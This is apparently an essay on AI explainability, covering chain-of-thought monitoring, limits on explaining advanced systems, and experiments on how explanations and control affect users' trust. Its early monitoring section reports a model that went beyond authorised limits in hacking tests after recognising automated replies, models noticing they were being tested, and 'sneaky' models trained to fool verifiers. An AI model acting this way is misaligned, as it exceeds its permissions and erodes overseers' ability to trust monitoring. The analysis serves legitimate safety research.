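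Often it won't matter whether an explanation matches the system's reasoning. A clerk who wants to know whether a loan applicant will repay needs a sound argument about her finances, and can check it against the facts. But a regulator who suspects the bank of discrimination has to know how the system made its decision, and a sound argument produced afterwards could hide the discrimination very effectively. Scientist AI is a research plan, and its short-term version would adapt an existing language model, so the same doubts about whether stated reasons are the real ones would apply to it at first.

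### What an incomplete explanation can still reveal

Korbak and colleagues answer much of this well by arguing that a chain of thought can be a valuable safety measure without representing the whole reasoning process. Models have written things like "Let's hack" before misbehaving, and one explained that it was transferring money because a website had told it to. People can act on statements like these without a complete account of the model's reasoning.

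In recent tests, the AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges with limits on what it could attack. Astra sometimes asked the user for permission to go beyond those limits, received only automated messages, and went ahead. In some of these cases, its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. Its actions alone could have been the result of an honest misunderstanding. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence that it was safe.

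Monitoring a model's chain of thought is more useful for detecting misbehaviour than for ruling it out. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 runs involve serious misbehaviour. The monitor catches 60 of these from the chain of thought and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless runs, which is 99. Of the 159 flagged runs, 38 per cent involve misbehaviour, compared with 1 per cent of all runs, so the flags are well worth investigating. Of the 9,841 unflagged runs, 40 still involve misbehaviour, or about 0.4 per cent, so the absence of a flag lowers the risk by only about 60 per cent.

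If a newer model writes less and reveals only 20 of the 100, a flag is still worth investigating, since 17 per cent of flagged runs are bad. But about 0.8 per cent of unflagged runs are bad too, so the absence of a flag is hardly more informative than not checking. These numbers are invented, but they show why a decline like Astra's matters even though its chain of thought still exposes some faults. A company that is reassured by an absence of flags will be the last to notice the decline. Korbak and colleagues warn against a "false sense of safety".

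If explanations reveal the real reason six times in ten, they are still useful to a developer who is looking for faults across thousands of runs, because the developer can use any faults that turn up. A loan applicant wants to know the reason for a single decision, and she can't safely act on an explanation that unreliable, though she may well believe it.

Giving a user the model's chain of thought might not help, even if she could follow it. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show chains of thought to users, who could then report problems. They recommended neither for nor against it. A company whose customers read its model's reasoning has a strong incentive to train that reasoning to look harmless, which could make it useless as evidence for everyone. Monitoring a model well may therefore conflict with showing users what they would like to see.

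More simply, a bank can test the particular claim it makes to the applicant. If it writes that she would have got the loan with debts of €6,000, a clerk can change that figure in her application and run the model again, several times if the results vary. If the model approves the loan, the claim is true of the model, however it works inside. But the claim can still be selective, since she might also have got the loan with her original debts and a different postcode.

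## Whether people can understand a system more capable than they are

If the bank's sentence about debts of €6,000 leaves out too much, the bank could add the applicant's postcode, then the next factor, and so on. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that this won't work for some decisions made by a sufficiently advanced system, because no explanation of them can be both complete and simple enough for people to understand.

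### Too simple or too large

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, defines two limits. A decision is unexplainable if nobody can give an explanation of it that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. It is incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. These seem to be nearly the same limit, seen first from the side of whoever gives the explanation and then from the side of whoever receives it. He applies them only to certain decisions, and he accepts that people can fully understand a program that plays noughts and crosses. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

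1. A completely accurate explanation includes everything that contributed to the decision.
2. In an advanced system, billions of numbers may contribute.
3. People can't understand an explanation of that size.
4. A shorter explanation leaves out some of what contributed, so it isn't completely accurate.
5. Therefore, no explanation of such a decision is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

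His example is a mortgage lender whose neural network considers a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all hundred, with the network's internal numbers, would be no use to an applicant. If the lender names only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also counted, and the network might have decided differently on those two alone.

The conclusion follows only if "accurate" means "complete", which it doesn't in ordinary use. The sentence about €6,000 is short and true, though it omits almost everything the model did. An incomplete explanation becomes false when someone presents it as complete. Every incomplete explanation fails Yampolskiy's standard, but some omissions matter more than others. If two facts account for 95 per cent of the gap between the applicant's score and the pass mark, she loses little by not hearing about the rest. If they account for 20 per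 cent, she may badly misjudge her chances next time.

Yampolskiy uses a counting argument to conclude that some decisions have no shorter complete description. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. He applies this to AI by treating a decision, its data and its model together as one long string.

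The counting argument is mathematically correct, but it describes strings in general, most of which look random. A credit model works because past loans contain patterns, and patterns make compression possible. A string can also compress well and still be hard to understand. The four million entries in the 1977 chess table can be compressed to the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line, which together reproduce the table exactly. Berliner and Day knew those rules and still couldn't win. Yampolskiy cites work that separates how hard a string is to comprehend from how far it will compress. That distinction supports his view that some things are hard to understand, but it weakens the counting argument as evidence for it.

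Yampolskiy compares a decision to a mathematical conjecture and its explanation to a proof. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says, roughly, that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. By analogy, some correct decisions might be impossible to prove correct. But an applicant rejected by a model wants to know why it rejected her, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent somebody from recording the finite calculation that produced the decision. Yampolskiy concedes that his comparison may not preserve the meaning of the decision.

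His remaining argument, the most intuitive, is that the gap between a superintelligent system and an adult may be larger than the gap between an adult and a five-year-old. Adults explain where babies come from to a five-year-old by simplifying until the account is barely true. A machine could hold a trillion items in short-term memory, while a person can hold about seven. However, adults don't have to understand everything at once and unaided. They write things down, divide the work, and invent concepts, as Michie's chess masters did. Nobody has shown whether there are ideas that people could never understand, however long they worked on them.

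### What Charlesworth's theorem covers

Yampolskiy also relies on a theorem by Charlesworth, who asked whether humans could understand software with full human-level intelligence. He quotes Charlesworth as saying that the theorem implies no agent, human or artificial, can satisfy "a rigorous and deductive interpretation of the self-comprehensibility challenge".

The theorem is therefore about an agent that tries to comprehend *itself*. Yampolskiy infers that a system that can't comprehend itself couldn't explain itself either. That is plausible for explanations the system gives, but engineers can also examine the system from outside with interpretability tools, which don't depend on its understanding of itself.

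The limit concerns "rigorous and deductive" understanding, which people don't always need. A doctor can treat kidney disease even though her understanding of the kidney is neither complete nor deductive. The limit also applies to people, so it can't be what makes an advanced AI system less safe than a loan officer.

### How complete an explanation has to be

Yampolskiy argues that these limits matter for safety because engineers need accurate explanations of failures to prevent further failures. He adds that people who get used to accepting a system's answers without explanation won't notice if the answers become wrong or manipulative.

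Both reasons support having some understanding of a system, but neither shows that the understanding has to be complete. Researchers needed only one fact about the pneumonia network, that it treated asthma as a good sign, to see that hospitals shouldn't use it to allocate care.

Partial understanding is less reassuring if the system chooses which part people get. Yampolskiy expects that advanced systems could tailor believable lies to each listener's mental capacity. Suppose a harmful habit contributes to every decision a system makes, and each explanation covers a random tenth of the contributing factors. The chance that 50 explanations all miss the habit is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If the system instead picks the tenth that looks best, a million explanations could miss it. Whether people choose what to ask about may therefore matter more than how much of a decision they understand.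 For example, a regulator can choose to test whether postcode affects a decision by resubmitting an application with only the postcode changed.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn from a stronger system. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people might lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

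They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, since these were likely to be difficult. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ be the network's internal activity at one step of the preferred line, z⁻ its activity at the same step of a rejected line, and v a list of weights. Schut and colleagues looked for weights that satisfied

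v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, and chose the v whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. The result is a candidate concept, something that the preferred lines have more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

Many candidate concepts were already familiar to players or applied to a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether the model chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because patterns from human games described those concepts too well to count them as new.

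Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. Next, the grandmaster studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
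|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, though the smallest gain was only one more puzzle solved. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move left a weakness near the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. After studying the line, the grandmaster could explain why provoking the pawn move was clever, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on that concept to solving two.

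Not every lesson worked. One concept involved taking space on the board instead of recovering lost material, and a grandmaster studying it found AlphaZero's move in the first round but rejected the corresponding move in the last. Players also often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played a different one, perhaps out of habit.

These results are evidence against the strongest reading of Yampolskiy's argument, since people learned something from a system far better than they are. But the study was small, and no comparison group studied the same number of unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have picked up AlphaZero's general style rather than the particular concepts. Three of the four had ratings above 2700, which makes the results weak evidence about ordinary players. The first filter also favoured ideas that were easy to teach, at least to another network. Many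 of the discarded candidates were probably not worth learning, so the 97.6 per cent discard rate doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's chess is beyond people.

The grandmasters learned chess concepts without learning how AlphaZero calculates, and nobody put the concepts into words for them. Berliner and Day learned little from watching a program make perfect moves, perhaps partly because nobody had grouped the moves to illustrate one idea at a time.

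### A test for explanations

Michie proposed a standard for this kind of teaching in 1988. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises his three grades of machine learning:

- **Weak.** The system's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong.** It also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules.
- **Ultra-strong.** It also gets people to understand what it has learned, and performance then rises above that of someone who studied only the data.

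*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) traces the classification to his idea of a human window. The textbook-style account in *Learning to Play* (2026) puts AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, in the weak grade, along with most modern machine learning.

The third grade is useful because researchers can test it without deciding what understanding is. But summaries of Michie differ about whose performance has to improve. The 2018 paper refers to the *joint* performance of person and machine, while *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) refers to the person's own. The difference matters because if the bank's clerk does better with the model's explanations on her screen, she may simply be accepting its answers. To find out whether it has taught her anything, the bank would have to take the model away and compare her decisions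 with those of a clerk who had spent the same time reading old loan files.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* credits Muggleton and colleagues with the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong learning, in 2018. They gave people logic programs that a machine had learned for a classification task, and the programs helped. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai and colleagues had people learn simple two-person games, either on their own or with rules that a machine had worked out. Compared with people who taught themselves, those given rules did significantly better when the rules stayed within limits the researchers had set for human mental capacity, but significantly worse when the rules exceeded them.

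This means an explanation can be harmful, not just useless. The harmful rules were too demanding for the people reading them, though not false as far as the finding goes. If a bank sent every applicant a complete and faithful account of its model, some might understand their finances less well than if it had sent nothing.

Fluent language doesn't guarantee good teaching either. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested explanations written by language models and found that they were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, which means choosing the most informative examples to ask about. Newer models may do better, and the same kind of test could show whether they do.

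AlphaZero does not fit neatly into Michie's grades. It misses the second grade because it never stated its ideas in symbols, but people who studied its play seem to have improved, as the third grade requires. The grandmaster study had no comparison group, so it does not clearly demonstrate that AlphaZero meets the third grade.

### The price of legibility

Yampolskiy considers a way around his own argument, which is to limit a system to decisions it can explain. He advises against this because the decisions would be worse, possibly dangerously so. How much worse depends on the system and the task.

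In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write solutions that a weaker reader could check. A small "verifier" model learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" one learned to write wrong solutions that would fool it. Over repeated rounds, the helpful model became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. The training also helped people checking solutions under time pressure judge the helpful model's work more accurately.

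They also became worse at judging the sneaky model's work. The same training can therefore produce clearer solutions or more convincing errors, depending on what the developer rewards.

Training a model to be legible may make it less accurate than training it only to get the right answer. The helpful model's improvement doesn't rule this out, because a model trained only for right answers might have improved more. The loss of accuracy would presumably be largest when the best solution uses an idea that the weaker verifier doesn't have, since the verifier might reject the solution.

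Whether the price is worth paying depends on what the reader can do with the extra clarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an opaque model gets 900 answers in 1,000 right and its user acts on all of them. A legible model gets only 850 right, but its user can check its work. She rejects 100 of the 150 wrong answers and, by mistake, 50 of the right ones, so she acts on 800 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If each right answer gains G and each wrong one loses L, the legible model is better when

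800G − 50L > 900G − 100L,

which means when L is more than twice G. But if the wrong answers are persuasive and she rejects only 25 of them, she acts on 800 right and 125 wrong, and the opaque model is better whatever the stakes.

Later measurements are mixed on whether making models legible reduces their capability. The models that Emmons and colleagues graded were both capable and highly legible, which suggests that the two can go together, but the decline in Astra's monitorability suggests that they may conflict. Neither result isolates the effect of training for legibility, because the models differ in many other ways.

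### Right, and not yet understood

Yampolskiy holds that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it is correct. Mathematics now provides many chances to see whether a proof is enough to explain a result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which the company had given roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

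OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. About 42 per cent of the main results have such a version (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). For the others, readers have to rely on the written argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 more (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable.

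A computer check can give people excellent grounds for believing a theorem without helping them understand why it is true. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand a manuscript on one of his own favourite problems. Poor writing accounts for some of the difficulty, but the quality varies. One reader called some of the texts AI slop, while another found that those he looked at cited other people's work better.

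Formal versions can also be far too large to read. When another OpenAI model settled a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages. The research institute Epoch AI reports that the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a deep earlier result that nobody had yet formalised. This resembles the choice Yampolskiy describes, except that here a specialist can learn from the short version and, because of the long one, safely trust what the short one omits.

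That arrangement works only if the two versions match. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, doesn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen thinks the code does represent a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If there are two proofs, mathematicians who struggled with the paper were trying to understand an argument the computer hadn't checked.

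People also have to know what the computer has checked. Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, told a Stanford symposium in the spring of 2026 that humans must still make sure that the formal statements and definitions say what the paper intends. The computer would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao, speaking at the same event, proposed judging understanding by whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. This test is similar to Michie's third grade because it measures what people can do after they have seen the machine's result.

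Mathematicians have traditionally expected authors to understand their own arguments. AGMAI, an advisory group that OpenAI consulted, says in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that authors should also verify their arguments and take responsibility for them, but that AI can now produce arguments for people who can do none of these things. OpenAI has separated these duties in practice. It accepted responsibility for the correctness of the proofs in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, while stating that AI had generated the arguments. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the recommendation of a summit of 32 mathematicians that formal proof should supplement existing practice.

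This arrangement is useful for safety because people can rely on a result they don't understand if they understand the statement that was proved and trust the checker. An engineer could let a more capable system design a braking program and require a machine-checked proof that the car always stops within a stated distance. She would need to understand the specification, including what it assumes about the road, but not the design. The method is much harder to apply to the bank's model, because nobody can write "treats applicants fairly" as a formal statement that everyone accepts. People still need to know what a system is doing when they can't specify what they want from it.

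Even when people can understand a system's results, doing so takes time. The average result in OpenAI's release took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, so 372 results would take about 1,100 hours, or 46 days, excluding failed attempts. If a specialist needed two weeks to understand each result, one person would need 14 years for all of them. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops to help, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports the advisory group's view that the release only begins the process of human understanding. Mathematicians can share the work and start with the most important results, and leaving a proof unread for ten years does no harm. But an operator who receives plans from a system faster than she can study them has to decide which ones to carry out without studying them.

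## How control and explanation change users' trust

A user who can't check every answer a system gives her still has to decide which ones to accept. Companies often hope that a slider or an explanation will make her more willing to accept them, but this extra trust helps her only if the additional answers she accepts are correct.

Suppose a system gives a user 100 answers, 80 of which are right. Her decision about each answer is correct if she accepts a right one or rejects a wrong one.

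| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| With explanations | 78 | 18 | 80 |

With explanations, the user accepts 96 answers instead of 80, so a company that measured only acceptance would report a success. But she makes no more correct decisions than before. She rejects eight fewer right answers but accepts nearly twice as many wrong ones, so she is worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

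The user could have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every answer the system gave. With explanations, she was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without them, she accepted 87.5 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. With them, she accepted 97.5 and 90 per cent, a gap of 7.5 points. Calibrated trust requires a wide gap, so an experiment that reports only how much people trusted a system can't show whether their trust was calibrated.

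### A small amount of control

People often refuse to use a forecasting model once they know that it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are bigger. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. In a university laboratory, 288 participants read nine facts about each of 20 high-school students and predicted each student's percentile on a standardised maths test. They earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts instead of their own, and they knew its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

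When participants had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. In another group, which could overrule half of the forecasts, 73 per cent chose it.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts. Of those who could not change them, 47 per cent chose the model. The share was 71 per cent among those who could move each forecast by up to 5 or up to 10 percentiles, and 68 per cent among those limited to 2. People with a limit of 2 moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average, less than they were allowed.

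The model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles, and people could adjust each one by only 2. Even someone who moved every forecast in the right direction could not have brought the average error below 15.5. People were more willing to use the model when they had this control, but it was far too weak to correct the model's typical mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but cared little about having more.

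### Whether the added trust was deserved

In one sense, the model deserved the extra trust, because it forecast better than the participants did. In the last round of a third study, with 818 people, those who relied on their own forecasts missed by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who used the model's forecasts unchanged missed by 18.2. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, but this improvement over the unchanged model could be due to chance. Those who could adjust them as much as they liked missed by 20.3. Participants chose their method from those offered, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, control seems to have helped mainly by getting people to use a better forecaster than themselves, and their corrections seem to have added little or made the forecasts worse.

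Whether people trusted the model for a good reason is less clear. According to Jacovi and colleagues, trust is warranted only if the model's actual ability causes it. In the third study, every participant worked with the same model, but only some could adjust its forecasts in the first round. Those participants were later more confident in the model relative to themselves, and 30 per cent of them chose to use it unchanged in the second round, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Since the model was the same for everyone, something other than its ability had raised their trust. Control may not have been the only cause, because the people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own and so never found out how badly they would have done.

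Being allowed to make small changes also made people more willing to use a human's forecasts. In a supplementary study, it raised the share who would use forecasts by an earlier, non-expert participant from 21 to 41 per cent.

A slider might therefore make people trust a poor model too, at least up to a point. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* reports a related result from an experiment where 750 online participants played a simple game with an automatic tool. When they could easily correct the tool's results by hand, they reported the same satisfaction even if the tool was very inaccurate. But satisfaction is different from trust, and people can reasonably not mind errors that are easy to fix. The participants also strongly preferred to do the work by hand, even though it was much slower, so being able to intervene doesn't always make people rely on automation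 more.

Dietvorst and colleagues offer their findings to managers who want employees and customers to use algorithms more. This advice is useful if the algorithm is good, but a bank with a poor model could also follow it by letting clerks adjust each score by two points, and perhaps receive fewer complaints.

Control can teach people something about a system if they see the effects at once. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of people played a video game in which an AI program balanced a pole on a moving cart. One player could influence the cart by moving two circles on the screen, and the other could see where the cart had to go. Nobody explained how the program or the circles worked. Within half an hour, 14 pairs were playing well, and 20 of the 22 players at the controls had worked out enough about the system to use it.

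Barbosa and Barbosa warned against giving people control of a model before they understand it, but these players gained a working understanding by using the controls. However, they could see their mistakes almost immediately, whereas a clerk who adjusts a credit score may wait years to learn whether the borrower repays.

### Seeing how a model works

Explanations might calibrate users' trust better than sliders, because a user who sees the reason for an answer might notice when the reason is bad. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and nearly the same predictions. Some people also saw how the model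 calculated each price, by adding a set amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Others saw the predictions without the calculation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see how the two-fact model worked were the best at guessing its predictions, so they did understand it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other people followed those of an eight-fact black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

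The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was much too high. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though it caused the error. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices one-tenth as high, gave the same result.

The other two experiments suggest a reason. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw the model. Those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the workings essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers overwhelmed people, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms.

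If so, these users needed help noticing what was unusual about the apartment more than they needed insight into the model. A bank clerk might likewise benefit more from a warning that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants than from a list of its weights. Time to think may also help. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) found in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy* that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it took longer to respond.

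### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when an AI system gives them advice and explains it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all the studies they reviewed, the system alone did better than people with its help. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI system's help 75 per cent, and the system alone 87 per cent. In another experiment, on predicting loan defaults, people with the model's help scored 0.68 on an accuracy scale where unaided people scored 0 and the model alone scored 1.

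Results like these can't show that explanations improve people's judgement, because anything that made people follow the better forecaster would have raised their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Some participants saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

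On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

Explanations did affect which of the AI's answers people accepted. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, as in the example of the 100 answers. On the book reviews, however, people corrected the AI's errors about 5 per cent better with an explanation, possibly because most people could see those errors anyway.

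Better explanations did not solve the problem. In the task with reviews, explanations chosen by a person did no better than those generated by a program. Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people reasons for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure AI less often, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

The confidence score is also useful because it summarises how the model did on past cases. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues adjusted the scores against such cases to better reflect how often the model was right. A user who sees 63 per cent beside one answer and 95 per cent beside another knows which to check first, even if she knows nothing about how the model works. This gives some support to the view that a tested record can replace understanding, but the support is limited. No group saw the AI's answers without the scores,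 so the experiment didn't measure how much the scores contributed. A score based on past cases may also be badly wrong about a new kind of case.

### When checking is cheap

Explanations can reduce misplaced trust when they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. In these studies, 731 people looked for the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

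In hard mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than people who saw only its answer. Explanations did not affect this overreliance in easy mazes. Overreliance also fell when the explanation took less effort to follow and when a right answer earned more money.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, perhaps without realising it. A simplified version of the idea needs three symbols. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, L what the user loses by accepting a wrong answer, and c what it costs her to check, in time and effort. If checking always catches the error and lets her avoid the loss, it is worth doing when

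e × L > c.

Suppose one in five of an AI's answers is wrong, and accepting a wrong one costs a user €10. Checking an answer is then worth up to €2 to her. If checking means redoing the task, which takes €3 worth of her time, she will accept the answer unchecked. If an explanation lets her check it in €1 worth of time, she will check it. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task itself won't change her decision, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

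The inequality also suggests that as a system becomes more accurate, its answers must cost less to check if users are to keep checking them. If the system improves until only one answer in 50 is wrong, checking is worth just 20 cents, and she will stop even though she has the better explanation. A second problem is that L is the user's own loss. A clerk who loses nothing when the model wrongly refuses an applicant has no selfish reason to check the refusal, however good the explanation is. If the bank could find wrong refusals, counting them in her performance review might do more good than improving the explanations.

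*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. It compares a useful explanation to the solution of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by going through the connections once.

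Similarly, a person can check a path drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it crosses a wall. The check is imperfect, because a bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no good one.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed this kind of checking. In the five cases where they did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 showed no such gain. The remaining three did, but they showed it without explanations too.

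The pattern is striking, but it rests on only five positive cases, and Fok and Weld knew the results when they did the sorting. The sorting is also open to dispute, because one of the five is an experiment by Feng with a quiz game, and Bansal and colleagues list an experiment by Feng with the same game among those where the AI did better alone.

If Fok and Weld are right, users can have calibrated trust in an answer without understanding the system that gave it. They argue that for this purpose it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to how the system reached its answer. For example, a correct path through a maze is useful even if the AI solved the maze another way. They limit the claim to decisions about single cases and accept that faithful explanations may help people debug a system or judge whether it will work in new conditions.

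Many decisions about people are hard to check. Nobody can verify today whether a borrower will repay in three years, and explaining which factors lowered her score doesn't change that. Fok and Weld list a lending experiment that used such explanations, and it didn't show people and the AI doing better together than either did alone.

But an explanation can contain facts that someone can check, such as a car debt that the applicant has already paid off. Checking it takes her very little effort, and she has the most to lose from an error, so in the inequality her c is low and her L is high. This makes her better placed than the clerk to check that fact, even though she knows less about lending.

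### When a language model writes the explanation

The experiments described so far mostly used highlighted words, tables of numbers or drawn paths as explanations. A chatbot can write a fluent reason for almost any answer, and a user may find the reason convincing without being able to check it. Kunz and Kuhlmann observe that researchers often regard explanations in ordinary language as meant to be plausible and build trust, rather than to describe the model faithfully.

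Whether people can check a written explanation depends on what they know. In an example adapted from Kunz and Kuhlmann, a chatbot states that 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 is 10, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 1 × 10 is 10. A reader who knows that multiplication comes before addition sees the mistake and gets 5.5. A reader who doesn't know the rule may trust the wrong answer more than if the chatbot had given only the number.

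Checking the facts in a language model's explanation can help users decide whether to trust its answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann mention a study by Ye and Durrett in which answers tended to be correct when people judged the explanations factually correct, although the strength of the link depended on the data. A false statement in the explanation is therefore a reason to doubt the answer, even if the explanation doesn't describe how the model reached it.

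The experiments Fok and Weld list give some idea of which written explanations help. Written reasons brought no joint gain in an experiment with multiple-choice questions about long documents. Interactive written explanations did bring a joint gain in two other experiments with multiple-choice questions. A passage from a trusted source also helped people answer factual questions, because they could see the answer in the passage. This suggests that a chatbot's users may gain more from a quotation they can look up than from a paragraph of reasoning, if they do look it up and the source is reliable.

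These experiments are from 2023 or earlier, so they are only a rough guide to how people use current chatbots. Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, and people use them for longer pieces of work, which take more effort to check. According to the inequality, both changes give users less reason to check.

### What people like and what helps them

People often value explanations that do not help them. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, 57 per cent of people who judged beer reviews with only a confidence score found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 70 per cent of those who also saw the best explanations, which a person had selected and which gave both sides when the AI was unsure. The figures were 49 and 65 per cent for book reviews, and 45 and 63 per cent for logic questions. None of the groups that saw these explanations made significantly more accurate decisions than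 those that saw only the confidence score.

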